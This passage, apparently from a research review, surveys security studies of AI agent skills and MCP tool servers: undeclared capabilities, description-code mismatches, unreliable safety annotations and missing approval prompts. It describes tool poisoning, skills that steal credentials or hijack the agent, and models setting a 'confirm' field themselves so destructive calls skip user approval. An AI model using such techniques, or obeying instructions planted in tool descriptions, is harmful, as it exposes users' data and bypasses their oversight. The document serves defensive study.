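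One possible explanation is that skills on ClawHub do more. Nearly half of all the listings studied scored zero for exposure, and most of these are style guides and reference texts. Such skills need hardly any permissions, so even a careless permission list will rarely leave one out. The study rated 65.6% of ClawHub's listings as carrying some risk, compared with 39.0% on skillsmp, and notes that ClawHub may have a smaller share of these texts.

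ClawHub's separate metadata may also contribute to the understatement. An author who has listed `curl`, a program for web requests, among the required programs might feel no need to repeat it in `allowed-tools`. The study's comparison used only this pre-approval list, so such a skill would count as understated even though its header names `curl` elsewhere, and even if its description mentioned downloads.

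A third possibility is that the two registries happen to have different publishers. Publishers on skillsmp contributed an average of 4.1 listings each, against 1.7 on ClawHub, so one prolific author with a careful template could noticeably raise the accuracy of skillsmp's 382 lists. A single project can differ greatly from the rest. In the scientific library, 61% of skills have the field, and the library's own team wrote most of its skills. Testing these explanations would require comparing skills of the same kind across the two registries, which nobody has yet done.

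### Why apps ask for too much

Researchers have made the same comparison for Android apps, browser extensions and skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. One study covered 199,295 Alexa skills. According to Pandey and colleagues, all the studies found that developers mostly requested more access than they needed.

Enforcement explains much of the difference. If an Android app tries to use the camera without declaring it, the system blocks it and the feature fails. The developer notices in the first test and adds the permission. A permission that the app no longer needs causes no failure, so unneeded permissions tend to accumulate. A skill can still use a tool it hasn't declared, so testing doesn't reveal the omission.

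Few developers would have published an app that understated its permissions, because the app would have been broken, so the contrast doesn't show that skill authors are more careless or less honest than app developers. But people who have learned from phones to find a short permission list reassuring will be misled here. A phone's permission list is an upper limit on what the app can reach through the system, and `allowed-tools` sets no such limit.

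The reversal may also not hold on skillsmp, despite the combined figure of 59%. The published percentages imply that about 340 of the 457 understated lists came from ClawHub and 117 from skillsmp. They also imply that at least 99 lists on skillsmp overstate without understating anything. If 18 of the 117 understated lists there also overstate something, the two errors are equally common on skillsmp. The study doesn't break down overstatement by registry, so it's unclear whether understatement or overstatement is more common there.

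### How far to trust the numbers

Every mismatch depends on a model's judgement of which capabilities a skill uses. The researchers had people check parts of the output, including reading 140 skills rated benign in full, and these contained no missed threats. That tests the verdicts on malice, but the researchers report no equivalent check of whether the model was right that a skill uses the network or a shell. When they scanned 89 listings again, 84% received the same verdict, so some of the capability labels would probably change in a second scan too. If the model infers a capability from a passing mention of a command, an accurate permission list will look incomplete.

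The test runs give some evidence that skills use capabilities their lists omit. Among the skills with lists, 91 used at least one of the comparable capabilities, and 54 of those used one that their list omitted. However, most runs had no control run without the skill, so some of that activity may have come from the agent itself.

Pandey and colleagues deliberately sampled the middle of the popularity range, leaving out the best-known skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone installs. One publisher accounts for 266 listings. On skillsmp, the measure of popularity was GitHub stars. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) avoided marketplaces of this type in *From Registry to Repository* because a project's stars may not reflect how many people use a skill in it. The percentages describe these 6,309 listings and could be quite different for either registry as a whole.

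The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work. No outside party has evaluated it, and its prompts and scoring rules are proprietary. The full scan results aren't public either, so others can't recompute the mismatch rates. The paper concludes that registries should examine what a skill can do rather than rely on its author's list. That conclusion favors a company with a scanner, an interest the authors disclose. This interest matters mostly for the mismatch rates. The finding that only one readable header in eight contains a list is much more reliable, because anyone can look for the field without using a model to judge what the skill does.

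## Comparing what a skill says with what it contains

The permission field is only a small part of what an author tells users about a skill. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared all of a skill's metadata and description with its code and instructions. They checked all 49,943 skills listed in OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They attributed most mismatches to careless documentation but predicted that one skill in twenty contained a multi-step attack.

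### The declared set and the actual set

The method sorts what skills do into 29 capability types, such as reading a file or sending data over the network, and groups these types into seven families. Seven types concern files, five concern text that tries to take control of the agent, four the network, and four running other programs. Environment variables, credentials and encoding (converting data into another format) have three types each.

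For each skill, the declared set D contains the types that the metadata and description mention. The actual set A contains the types for which the code or instructions give evidence. Subtracting one set from the other gives the two kinds of mismatch:

- **A − D** is what the skill can do but doesn't declare. The skill understates these capabilities.
- **D − A** is what the skill declares but doesn't do. The skill overstates these.

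Wu and colleagues call A the actual set, but they infer it without running the skill. Their A is also much narrower than Li and colleagues' A, which covers everything the agent could do in its session.

The body of SKILL.md could belong on either side, because it both describes the skill to the user and tells the agent what to do. Wu and colleagues treat it as instructions, so it counts toward A. Under this reading, a sentence in the body saying that the skill reads a password is evidence of the capability but doesn't declare it. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, an earlier company post about the same work, puts the body on the declared side. The choice matters because many skill authors explain in the body what they leave out of the header.

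### How code analysis and a language model fill the sets

Metadata has fixed fields, so an ordinary program can read the declared capabilities from it. The description is free text, so a language model reads it and lists the capabilities claimed there.

To find a skill's actual capabilities, the method uses static analysis, which examines Python, JavaScript and shell scripts without running them. The simplest checks search for known patterns, such as the name of a function that opens files. More elaborate checks parse the code into a tree that represents its structure, so they can follow a value from one line to another. A language model reads the skill's instructions, where a capability may appear as a sentence instead of a function call.

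Language models sometimes report capabilities that a skill doesn't have, so Wu and colleagues apply three filters to the models' output. They discard any answer that merely repeats the list of 29 types. They require a quotation from the skill's files for every capability, and a program checks that the quoted words occur there. For high-risk capabilities, such as access to credentials, they also require certain keywords nearby. The quotation check removes 5.7% of the capabilities the models report, including some correct ones for which a model misquoted the files.

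The two sets don't show how a skill uses its capabilities together. A skill that reads a token and sends data might send the token, or it might use the token locally and send something else. The analysis distinguishes these cases with taint analysis, which traces data from its source to its destination. It marks a sensitive value when the script reads it, and keeps the mark when the script copies the value into another variable or converts it to another format. If a marked value reaches a function that sends data, the analysis reports a flow from that source to the network.

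Wu and colleagues flag four multi-step patterns separately from the 29 types: sending private data out, downloading and running code, running disguised code, and moving file contents in ways the skill doesn't declare.

### An invented example

Suppose a skill called `weekly-report` has the description "Uploads the weekly sales report to the team dashboard." Its metadata lists four permissions: running a program, reading files, writing files and sending data over the network. The instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script, which opens the report, reads a token from the environment variable `DASHBOARD_TOKEN`, and sends both to the dashboard. An earlier version also saved a copy of each report. The author removed that step but left the permission to write files.

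| Capability type | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Read a file | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Send data over the network | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Read a sensitive environment variable | No | Yes | Understated |
| Write a file | Yes | No | Overstated |

Reading the token is the only capability in A but not in D, and writing files is the only one in D but not in A. The trace also shows that the token leaves the machine, which the author never mentioned.

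The flow is harmless here because the dashboard needs the token to identify the uploader. But a skill that sent the token to a thief's server could have the same sets and flow, since the capability types don't include the address. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to read the line of code that sends the data, and the method gives the file and line number for each finding.

The author could remove both mismatches by declaring the token and deleting the permission to write files, without changing what the script does. A skill without mismatches has a complete description, but it may still be dangerous.

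### Results for 49,943 skills

The scan found 250,706 mismatches, or about five per skill. 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch that fits the paper's classification. By a broader count, the share is 91.0%.

Wu and colleagues then tried to separate accidental mismatches from malicious ones. They sorted mismatches with similar explanations into 137 groups and labelled 163,754 mismatches, about two-thirds of the total, with a likely cause. Fixed rules determined the label in 45.9% of cases. A language model labelled the rest, considering all of a skill's mismatches together so that it could recognise several steps of one attack.

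The classifier attributed 81.1% of the labelled mismatches to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The oversight group includes cases it found ambiguous, so the share it positively judged innocent is lower than 81.1%. Another 86,952 mismatches have no label. Even if none of those were hostile, hostile mismatches would make up about 12% of the total.

Documentation errors are the largest cause, at 38.2% of the labelled mismatches. Most are overstatements, where the skill declares something its files don't do. An overstated description is less serious than an overstated permission field because it doesn't remove any prompts. The user may install a skill that lacks a declared feature, but the agent gains no access.

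The largest hostile label is credential theft, at 8.2%. The share of mismatches labelled hostile varies widely between families and patterns:

| Family or multi-step pattern | Labelled hostile |
|---|---|
| Text that tries to control the agent | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Running other programs | 12% |
| Files | 10% |
| Running disguised code | 90% |
| Downloading code and running it | 86% |
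| Sending private data out | 58% |
| Undeclared movement of file contents | 8% |

Many legitimate skills read files or use the network, so finding both in one skill is more informative than finding either alone. A registry that sent every undeclared file access to a security reviewer would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

These shares partly reflect how the researchers built the classifier. Its rules take the capability type as an input, so a type they consider suspicious is more likely to receive a hostile label. The family with the highest share also consists of types they defined as threats from the start. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about what the developers who wrote those skills intended.

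One skill can have many mismatches, so hostile skills have to be counted separately from hostile mismatches. The classifier rated 4,397 skills, or 8.8% of the registry, as malicious. Of these, 2,490 had predicted multi-step attack chains, which is the 5.0% of the registry given in the paper's summary. In 70.5% of the skills with chains, the predicted attacks include stealing a secret and sending it out, taking control of the agent before sending data out, or both. Nobody ran these skills to confirm the attacks, and Wu and colleagues describe them as candidates for review.

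They propose that registries always review the 5.0% for security and look at another 16.8% in context. Another 57.9% of all skills have mismatches that need only better documentation.

### Why other studies report such different rates

Pandey and colleagues found a mismatch in 78% of the permission fields they checked, which is close to Wu and colleagues' 80.0% only by coincidence. Pandey and colleagues checked only skills with a filled-in field, and compared only five classes of action. Wu and colleagues covered a whole registry and compared 29 types, including access to credentials and environment variables, so there were many more chances for a mismatch.

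For example, Pandey and colleagues would have excluded `weekly-report` from their comparison if its header had no `allowed-tools` line. Even if the header had that line, they would not have counted the undeclared token.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) used another definition in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* They counted the whole of SKILL.md as the description and looked only for security-relevant behaviour in the code that went beyond that description. Two of them independently reviewed all 4,556 skills in the study, each of which came with code. They found undeclared behaviour in 9.4%. In another 24.3%, the description was merely less detailed than the code. For example, it might say that the skill produces a report without naming the file that the script writes.

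The pattern in `weekly-report` was the most common in that study. Of the 413 skills that both the researchers' scanner and the reviewers identified as inconsistent, 212 used a credential and sent it to an outside service with no mention of this in their descriptions.

In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and found inconsistencies in 259 (52%). Two reviewers annotated each skill, and a third settled disagreements. Across these skills and 133 from a security test set, the reviewers recorded three kinds of inconsistency: 218 promised features that didn't exist, 183 cases of code contradicting the documentation, and only 41 undeclared behaviours.

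Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, found inconsistencies in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub. They counted conflicts between two documents and wrong assumptions about the user's system as inconsistencies, but mostly left out undocumented capabilities, which they regard as typically benign.

| Study | Skills | What counts as the declaration | What counts as a mismatch | Share of skills |
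|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 in OpenClaw's registry | Metadata and description | Understating or overstating any of 29 capability types | 80.0% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 770 with a permission field | The permission field | Understating or overstating any of five classes | 78% |
| Fan and colleagues | 488 from GitHub | Documents and stated requirements | Mostly missing features, contradictions and wrong assumptions | 67.4% |
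| Meng and colleagues | 500 most downloaded on ClawHub | Any text that promises a behaviour | Missing, undeclared or contradictory behaviour | 52% |
| He and colleagues | 4,556 with code | All of SKILL.md | Undeclared security-relevant behaviour | 9.4% |

The best estimate is that about one skill in ten contains code that does something not mentioned anywhere in its SKILL.md. He et al. measured this directly. The results for ClawHub's 500 most popular skills are consistent with this estimate, since the 41 undeclared behaviours found there affected at most 41 skills, or 8%.

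Most people probably don't read the whole file before installing a skill. The 80.0% figure reflects their situation better because it leaves out explanations in the body of the file. But it also includes skills that declare capabilities they don't have, so it isn't the share of skills that do more than they declare.

### How well the labels hold up

Wu and colleagues had three language models check part of the scan by judging 167 capability decisions from 69 skills. By majority vote, the models found 68.9% of the reported capabilities correct. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 84.4% when judging alone. The majority vote is the safer figure because that model had also done the extraction for the registry scan and the intent labelling. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it was therefore partly grading its own work.

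The panel also estimated that the method finds roughly 65–70% of the capabilities that are present. The true number of mismatches could be higher or lower than 250,706, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to infer that this figure is a lower bound. When the method misses a capability in the code, it can hide a real mismatch. It can also create a false mismatch, either by reporting a capability that the code lacks or by missing one in the description, which makes an accurate declaration look incomplete. At these error rates, the method wrongly reports about as many capabilities as it misses.

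Some findings have better support than others. About 55% of the mismatches rest on code, 17% on instructions, and 29% on text that the researchers could not verify. The panel found 74.8% of the capabilities correct where code supported the mismatch and 64.6% where only instructions did. It accepted a higher share of the decisions about multi-step patterns, 83.3% of 42.

The appendix also includes a blinded human study of 150 items. Even a random sample of that size would give the overall error rate only to within about eight percentage points, and it would be too small to check the hostile share of each family separately. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave human labeling at the scale of the registry to future work. The rate reported by He and colleagues is more reliable because people reviewed every skill, although judging whether a broad description covers a specific action still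 takes interpretation.

Meng and colleagues left the method out of their comparison in August 2026 because no public implementation was available, so outsiders could not test it. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that skills need checking.

### What static analysis cannot see

Static analysis can miss disguised code, as well as code that a program assembles or functions that it selects only while running. Wu and colleagues state that their method is not robust against an attacker who has read the paper. The method also can't report a capability outside its 29 types, such as heavy use of a graphics processor.

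A scanner can also miss code that nobody tried to disguise. He and colleagues' scanner missed 15 of the inconsistent skills that reviewers found. In 14 of those cases, the scanner looked for known function calls, but the skill did the same thing through a service's own library, a helper function or another form not on the scanner's list.

Correctly identifying an inconsistency doesn't show how it will affect a session. To measure this, Fan and colleagues chose 49 real inconsistencies and built a task around each, so that the agent would naturally encounter the faulty part of the skill. They also made a copy of each skill with only that fault repaired. Three models attempted every task three times with each version, and a program scored the results.

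The repairs raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 74% to 88% and Qwen3.6-35B's from 71% to 79%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 87% to 89%. All three models read the skill in nearly every run, so the difference came from what they did next. Haiku followed the fault and failed in 30% of its runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, which more often worked around the problem. The tasks measured failure rather than leaks, but the results show that the same fault can greatly affect one model and hardly affect another.

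Running a skill also reveals problems that reading its files does not. Pandey and colleagues flagged 3,339 listings for risky behaviour, 978 by both methods, 1,653 only by reading the files, and 708 only by a test run. Reading can cover code that a test run never reaches, such as a setup script that none of the skill's other files mention. But a script may send data to a particular destination only when given a certain input, and a test run with that input can reveal this even if the code gave no clear sign of it.

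## Descriptions and safety labels on tool servers

Someone who installs a skill gets its scripts along with its description and can compare the two. With a tool server, the model has to choose a tool based on the tool author's description, without seeing the code. Authors can also attach safety labels to their tools, such as "read-only", but the protocol cannot check whether the descriptions or labels are accurate.

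### What the model receives

*Tools* (2026), the page of the Model Context Protocol specification that defines how servers list their tools, gives the example of a tool called `get_weather`. The tool has a one-line description and an input schema, which defines the fields to fill in. Here the only field is the location. If a user asks whether it will rain in New York, the model matches the question to this tool and fills in the city.

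The function behind a tool may do things that the model can't learn from the tool's description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have harmless reasons for this, such as improving recommendations, but the description mentions only the weather.

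The input schema restricts the form of a call but can leave its effects unrestricted. Another tool in the specification runs database commands entered in a text field, which can hold a command to read a table or one to delete it.

The description therefore has to supply most of the model's information about a tool, and its wording affects which tool the model picks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, tested servers that did the same job but had different descriptions. Models chose the server that met the researchers' standard for description quality 72% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. Few developers write descriptions that carefully. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers on GitHub. Of the tools' descriptions, 65% gave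 only the basic function and 7% included a security restriction.

A description can also change how a model uses a tool after choosing it. When Shi, Fu and colleagues added security guidance to descriptions and had the model review its planned calls, attacks on vulnerable tools succeeded 0.13% of the time. A hostile author can also put instructions to the model in a description, which researchers call tool poisoning. A poisoned description may still match the code, so comparing the two won't always reveal the attack.

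### Description-code inconsistency

Shi, Zhang and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if the function its description claims differs from the function in the code, or if the code has effects that the description doesn't disclose. They count the tool's name and input schema as part of the description, since the model receives those too. Writing Φ for functions and Ψ for effects on the surroundings, the condition is:

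Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed)

A tool's claimed function must match its actual function exactly, so claiming either too much or too little is an inconsistency. For effects, the only inconsistency is leaving one out of the description. If a description warns that the tool writes a file and the tool never does, the description is still consistent.

The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a tool that searches for files.

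| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
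| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every account on the machine, then searches |
| Undeclared data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the user's query to a remote server |

Some of these overlap. The undeclared cloud search also sends data off the machine, because the query has to go to the storage provider. The ambiguous tool may do nothing harmful, but the word "process" doesn't show the model whether the tool searches files or deletes them.

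Overclaiming can cause harm when the missing feature is a safeguard, even though a feature that doesn't exist can't leak anything. With skills, an overstated description mostly leaves the user without a promised feature. One real tool in the study, however, submits orders to a trading exchange. Its description promises a confirmation prompt that requires the user's approval, but the code submits the order straight away. A model that relied on the description might place an order before the user has reviewed it.

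### Asking the question both ways

To find such cases, Shi and colleagues built a checker that reads each tool's code without running it. It starts from the function behind the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as reading an environment variable or sending a web request. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the collected code with the tool's description.

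The model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. It tends to agree when asked whether the description and code are consistent, unless the mismatch is obvious, but it flags harmless details when asked whether they are inconsistent. The checker therefore prompts the model with both questions. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, the checker accepts that label. Otherwise, a third prompt has the model compare both sets of reasons with the code and choose a label.

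The researchers tested this on 400 tools, of which the checker had flagged half and passed half. Two researchers judged every tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 inconsistent tools.

| Prompts | Inconsistent tools found | Flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 47% | 96% | 73% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 100% | 79% | 87% |
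| Both, with a third to decide | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The third prompt was needed for 38% of the tools, so the two questions often led to different answers. Using only the first question would have missed more than half of the inconsistent tools. This is a reason for caution about any mismatch rate based on one prompt to one model.

The 97% in the bottom row's first column is too high for the full survey, however. The checker had flagged half of the test tools, but it flagged only about one in nine tools in the survey. Of the 200 test tools it had passed, 5 (2.5%) were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among the roughly 15,100 it passed in the survey, and found about 83% of all the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it depends on five errors.

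Security scanners can't fill this gap, since most look for other problems. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. The comparison favours the researchers' checker, because they drew the test set from its results. Even so, these low counts mean that a clean scan is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

### One tool in ten

The survey covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for tool servers. The checker found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare. Correcting for the error rates in the test would raise the 11.2% to about 13%. The remaining 2,170 tools had no description. Python's toolkit for building servers can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of a function, so a programmer who skips the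 comment publishes a tool without a description.

About a third of the servers (775) had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases. Tools on the same server also tended to have the same kind of fault, probably because their developers reused templates and habits. A user who finds one bad description on a server therefore has good reason to check the others.

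Most cases (75.2%) concerned the tool's main function. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers describe features they intend to build. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest another possible incentive to overclaim, since models choose well-described tools more often and can't check the claims. But the descriptions that models chose more often in that experiment met a standard that includes accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that exaggeration gets a tool chosen more often.

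Undisclosed side effects made up the other 24.8%, or about 473 tools. Data leakage is one of three subtypes in this group, so it was the main fault in fewer than 2.5% of the 19,200 tools. The number of tools that send data out without disclosing it could be higher, because the study counted each case only under its main subtype. For example, one tool claims to convert PDFs "locally", so a user might choose it for confidential documents, but it uploads the files to an outside service. This makes it both an overclaim and a leak.

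Another tool in the survey is supposed to repeat a message back, but it also adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. The key ends up in the model's prompt, though it doesn't go directly to an outsider.

The 9.93% is close to the 9.4% of skills in which He and colleagues found undeclared behaviour, but they counted only security-relevant actions that the documentation left out. In more than a third of the cases here, the problem is instead that the code doesn't do what the description says. The rate of undisclosed behaviour on tool servers is therefore lower than 9.93%, at least by this method. The survey didn't cover servers written in other languages. The method also needs source code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish, and a user can't confirm that published code is what the operator runs.

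### Four safety labels

Descriptions are free text, so ordinary software can't easily act on them. Since March 2025 the protocol has also had annotations, which are labels with fixed meanings that a server's author may put on each tool. One is a display title, and the other four are each true or false. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference for the official Python toolkit, defines these four as follows.

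| Annotation | Meaning if true | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same input has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

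The destructive and idempotent labels are meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only. A tool that deletes a named file is destructive and may also be idempotent, since deleting the file a second time changes nothing.

A host that follows the defaults has to treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data and contact the outside world. Marking such a tool as destructive only confirms the default. Only labels that mark a tool as less risky can change a cautious host's decision, and a dishonest author would want to fake those labels.

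The specification requires clients, the parts of hosts that talk to servers, to treat annotations as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers". The toolkit reference adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog traces the rule to a dispute during the original design. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore such labels completely. The designers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

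The rule leaves open what makes a server trusted. A company that runs its own servers for its own staff has good reason to trust their labels. But according to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed. Under that practice, the rule protects almost nobody, because a server's labels matter only after it is installed.

An overview in the specification's November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), applies the same distrust to descriptions of a tool's behaviour in general, including annotations. This broader guidance is harder to apply because a model needs the description to choose a tool sensibly, whereas a host can ignore a label from an unknown server and ask the user anyway.

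### What an accurate label leaves out

Even an honest author can't use the four labels to warn about secrets. The tool that repeats a message along with a secret key changes nothing and contacts nobody, so its author could truthfully mark it as read-only and closed to the outside world. A tool that reads private email may also be read-only, but it supplies one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its danger depends on the other tools in the session, which a label on one tool can't describe. The blog post acknowledges this and recommends network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee.

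By March 2026, contributors had submitted five proposals for new annotations or related features. One would mark tools that handle secrets, another unsafe output, and a third, by authors at GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and data sensitivity. The protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group discusses such proposals, and its page still listed the third as a draft that spring (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change list for the July 2026 revision includes no new annotations and no changes to existing ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That revision is still current, and the protocol's blog gives a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Researchers have also proposed manifests for tool servers, which other software would enforce.

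### How authors use the labels

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels on remote servers in the protocol's official registry. In July 2026 they contacted all 9,234 servers that listed a web address and asked each for its tools. A little over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

A single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. This raised the share of tools with at least one label to 74%, so the figures without Pipeworx give a better idea of what other publishers do.

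| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructive label that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row needs explanation. Authors set the destructive label, to true or false, on 65.8% of all tools. Most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. The label applied on only 12.9% of all tools, and authors had set it to false on most of those.

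The other 87% of tools don't necessarily need this label, because it has no use on a read-only tool. The larger problem is the 26.0% of tools without annotations, which a host that follows the defaults has to treat as potentially destructive. Together with the 3.1% whose authors marked them as potentially destructive, at least 29% of tools fall into this group, about nine in ten of them because the author left the labels out. Such a host can't distinguish an unlabelled weather lookup from a tool that deletes a database.

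The census also leaves out servers that run on the user's own machine under the user's account. Trofimov and Novikov excluded 9,454 servers in the registry that had no web address, because listing their tools would have meant running their code. The sample from Shi, Fu and colleagues suggests that labels may be scarcer on servers people download, as only 325 of its 1,856 tools (18%) had any annotations. The comparison is loose because the sample covers just 100 popular projects and was collected at a different time.

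Neither count shows whether the labels are true. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, and a publisher that labels thousands of tools from a template may not have judged each one. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found destructive tools that their developers had marked as read-only or non-destructive. However, few of the 41 open-source hosts and toolkits they examined use annotations to decide when to ask the user.

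## Approval prompts and what users approve

A label that marks a tool as destructive helps only if some program acts on it, normally by prompting the user for approval before the call. Either the host or the tool server can show this prompt, but with default settings, neither does in most of the combinations researchers have checked. When a prompt appears, many users approve it without reading it closely.

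### Who can ask

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that the host ask the user before a tool call. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse the call, but it doesn't prescribe how to involve the user.

A tool server can put a question to the user only through elicitation, in which the server sends the question to the host and the host displays it. For example, if the model calls a tool that deletes a database, the server can respond with a question about whether the user really wants to delete the customer records. The user can accept, decline, or close the window without choosing. The host then sends the call again with the user's response attached, and the server goes ahead or stops. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires hosts to show which server sent the question and to offer clear ways to decline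 and cancel. Since the July 2026 revision, a server may send a question only while it is processing a request from the host. Every question therefore results from something the user or the agent started, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026).

Servers must not use these on-screen forms to collect passwords or keys. A server that needs a secret sends the user to a web page to enter it, so the secret never reaches the host or the model. Here "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page.

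If a host doesn't support elicitation, a server that would normally ask the user for confirmation has to either refuse the call or go ahead without asking. The specification requires servers to handle this situation but, as Yao and colleagues point out, doesn't prescribe either response. The server also has no way to check whether the host has already asked the user.

The server and the host may therefore each leave confirmation to the other. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server in the registry requests confirmation before it drops a database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the request. By default, the hosts Cline and LibreChat neither relay such requests nor prompt before calls to tool servers, so a user who connects that server to either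 host can lose a database without seeing a prompt.

### How often nobody asks

Yao and colleagues examined the source code of 1,000 server projects sampled from the official registry. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models labelled 366 tools and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 tools classed as destructive. After weighting the sample and adding destructive tools that their first search had missed, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

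| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person approves | 0.5% |

In the third row, the tool typically has a field such as `confirm` and does not run until the field is true. The model fills in this field, so the user may never be told about it. Yao and colleagues tested this on opencode and four toolkits for building agents, with a request to delete an old note. On all five, the model set the field itself. This did no harm because the user had asked for the deletion, but the field would not have stopped the model from deleting the wrong note.

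Even tools that request approval often don't require it from the user. In the sample, 168 tools use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 accept confirmation from the model instead, and only 38 refuse.

Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary tool-server call in 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 toolkits). In 32 of them, the call goes through without approval by default. These are all 16 toolkits and 16 of the applications, including Goose, Open WebUI and n8n. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. The toolkits' makers generally expect developers to add approval themselves, and 12 of the 16 toolkits provide some way to do it.

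*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), a larger study, found similar results. Of the 1,723 open-source applications it examined, 37.2% had an approval step that blocks a call until the user approves it, and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, which controls what the model can call but not when. One in five had neither control.

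Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications to find out how often a destructive call would go unchecked. In 60.7% of these pairs, the tool runs without any enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, and the server requests approval through elicitation in only 2.0%, so whether the user gets a prompt depends almost entirely on the host.

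The 60.7% is a share of software combinations, not of actual calls, so an application with a handful of users counts as much as VS Code. Users can change the defaults. The share also depends on which hosts are included. It fell to 47.5% when the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, and relied on their documentation.

### What more prompts would cost

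Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone on one side changed their defaults. The figures below are shares of pairs with the 25 applications.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses a destructive call | Harmless tool triggers a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
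| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to users barely helps because so few servers send any. Requiring an answer for every destructive tool would eliminate unapproved calls, but most calls would fail, including some the user had already approved in the host. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval, so that servers would need to refuse calls only when nobody had asked the user.

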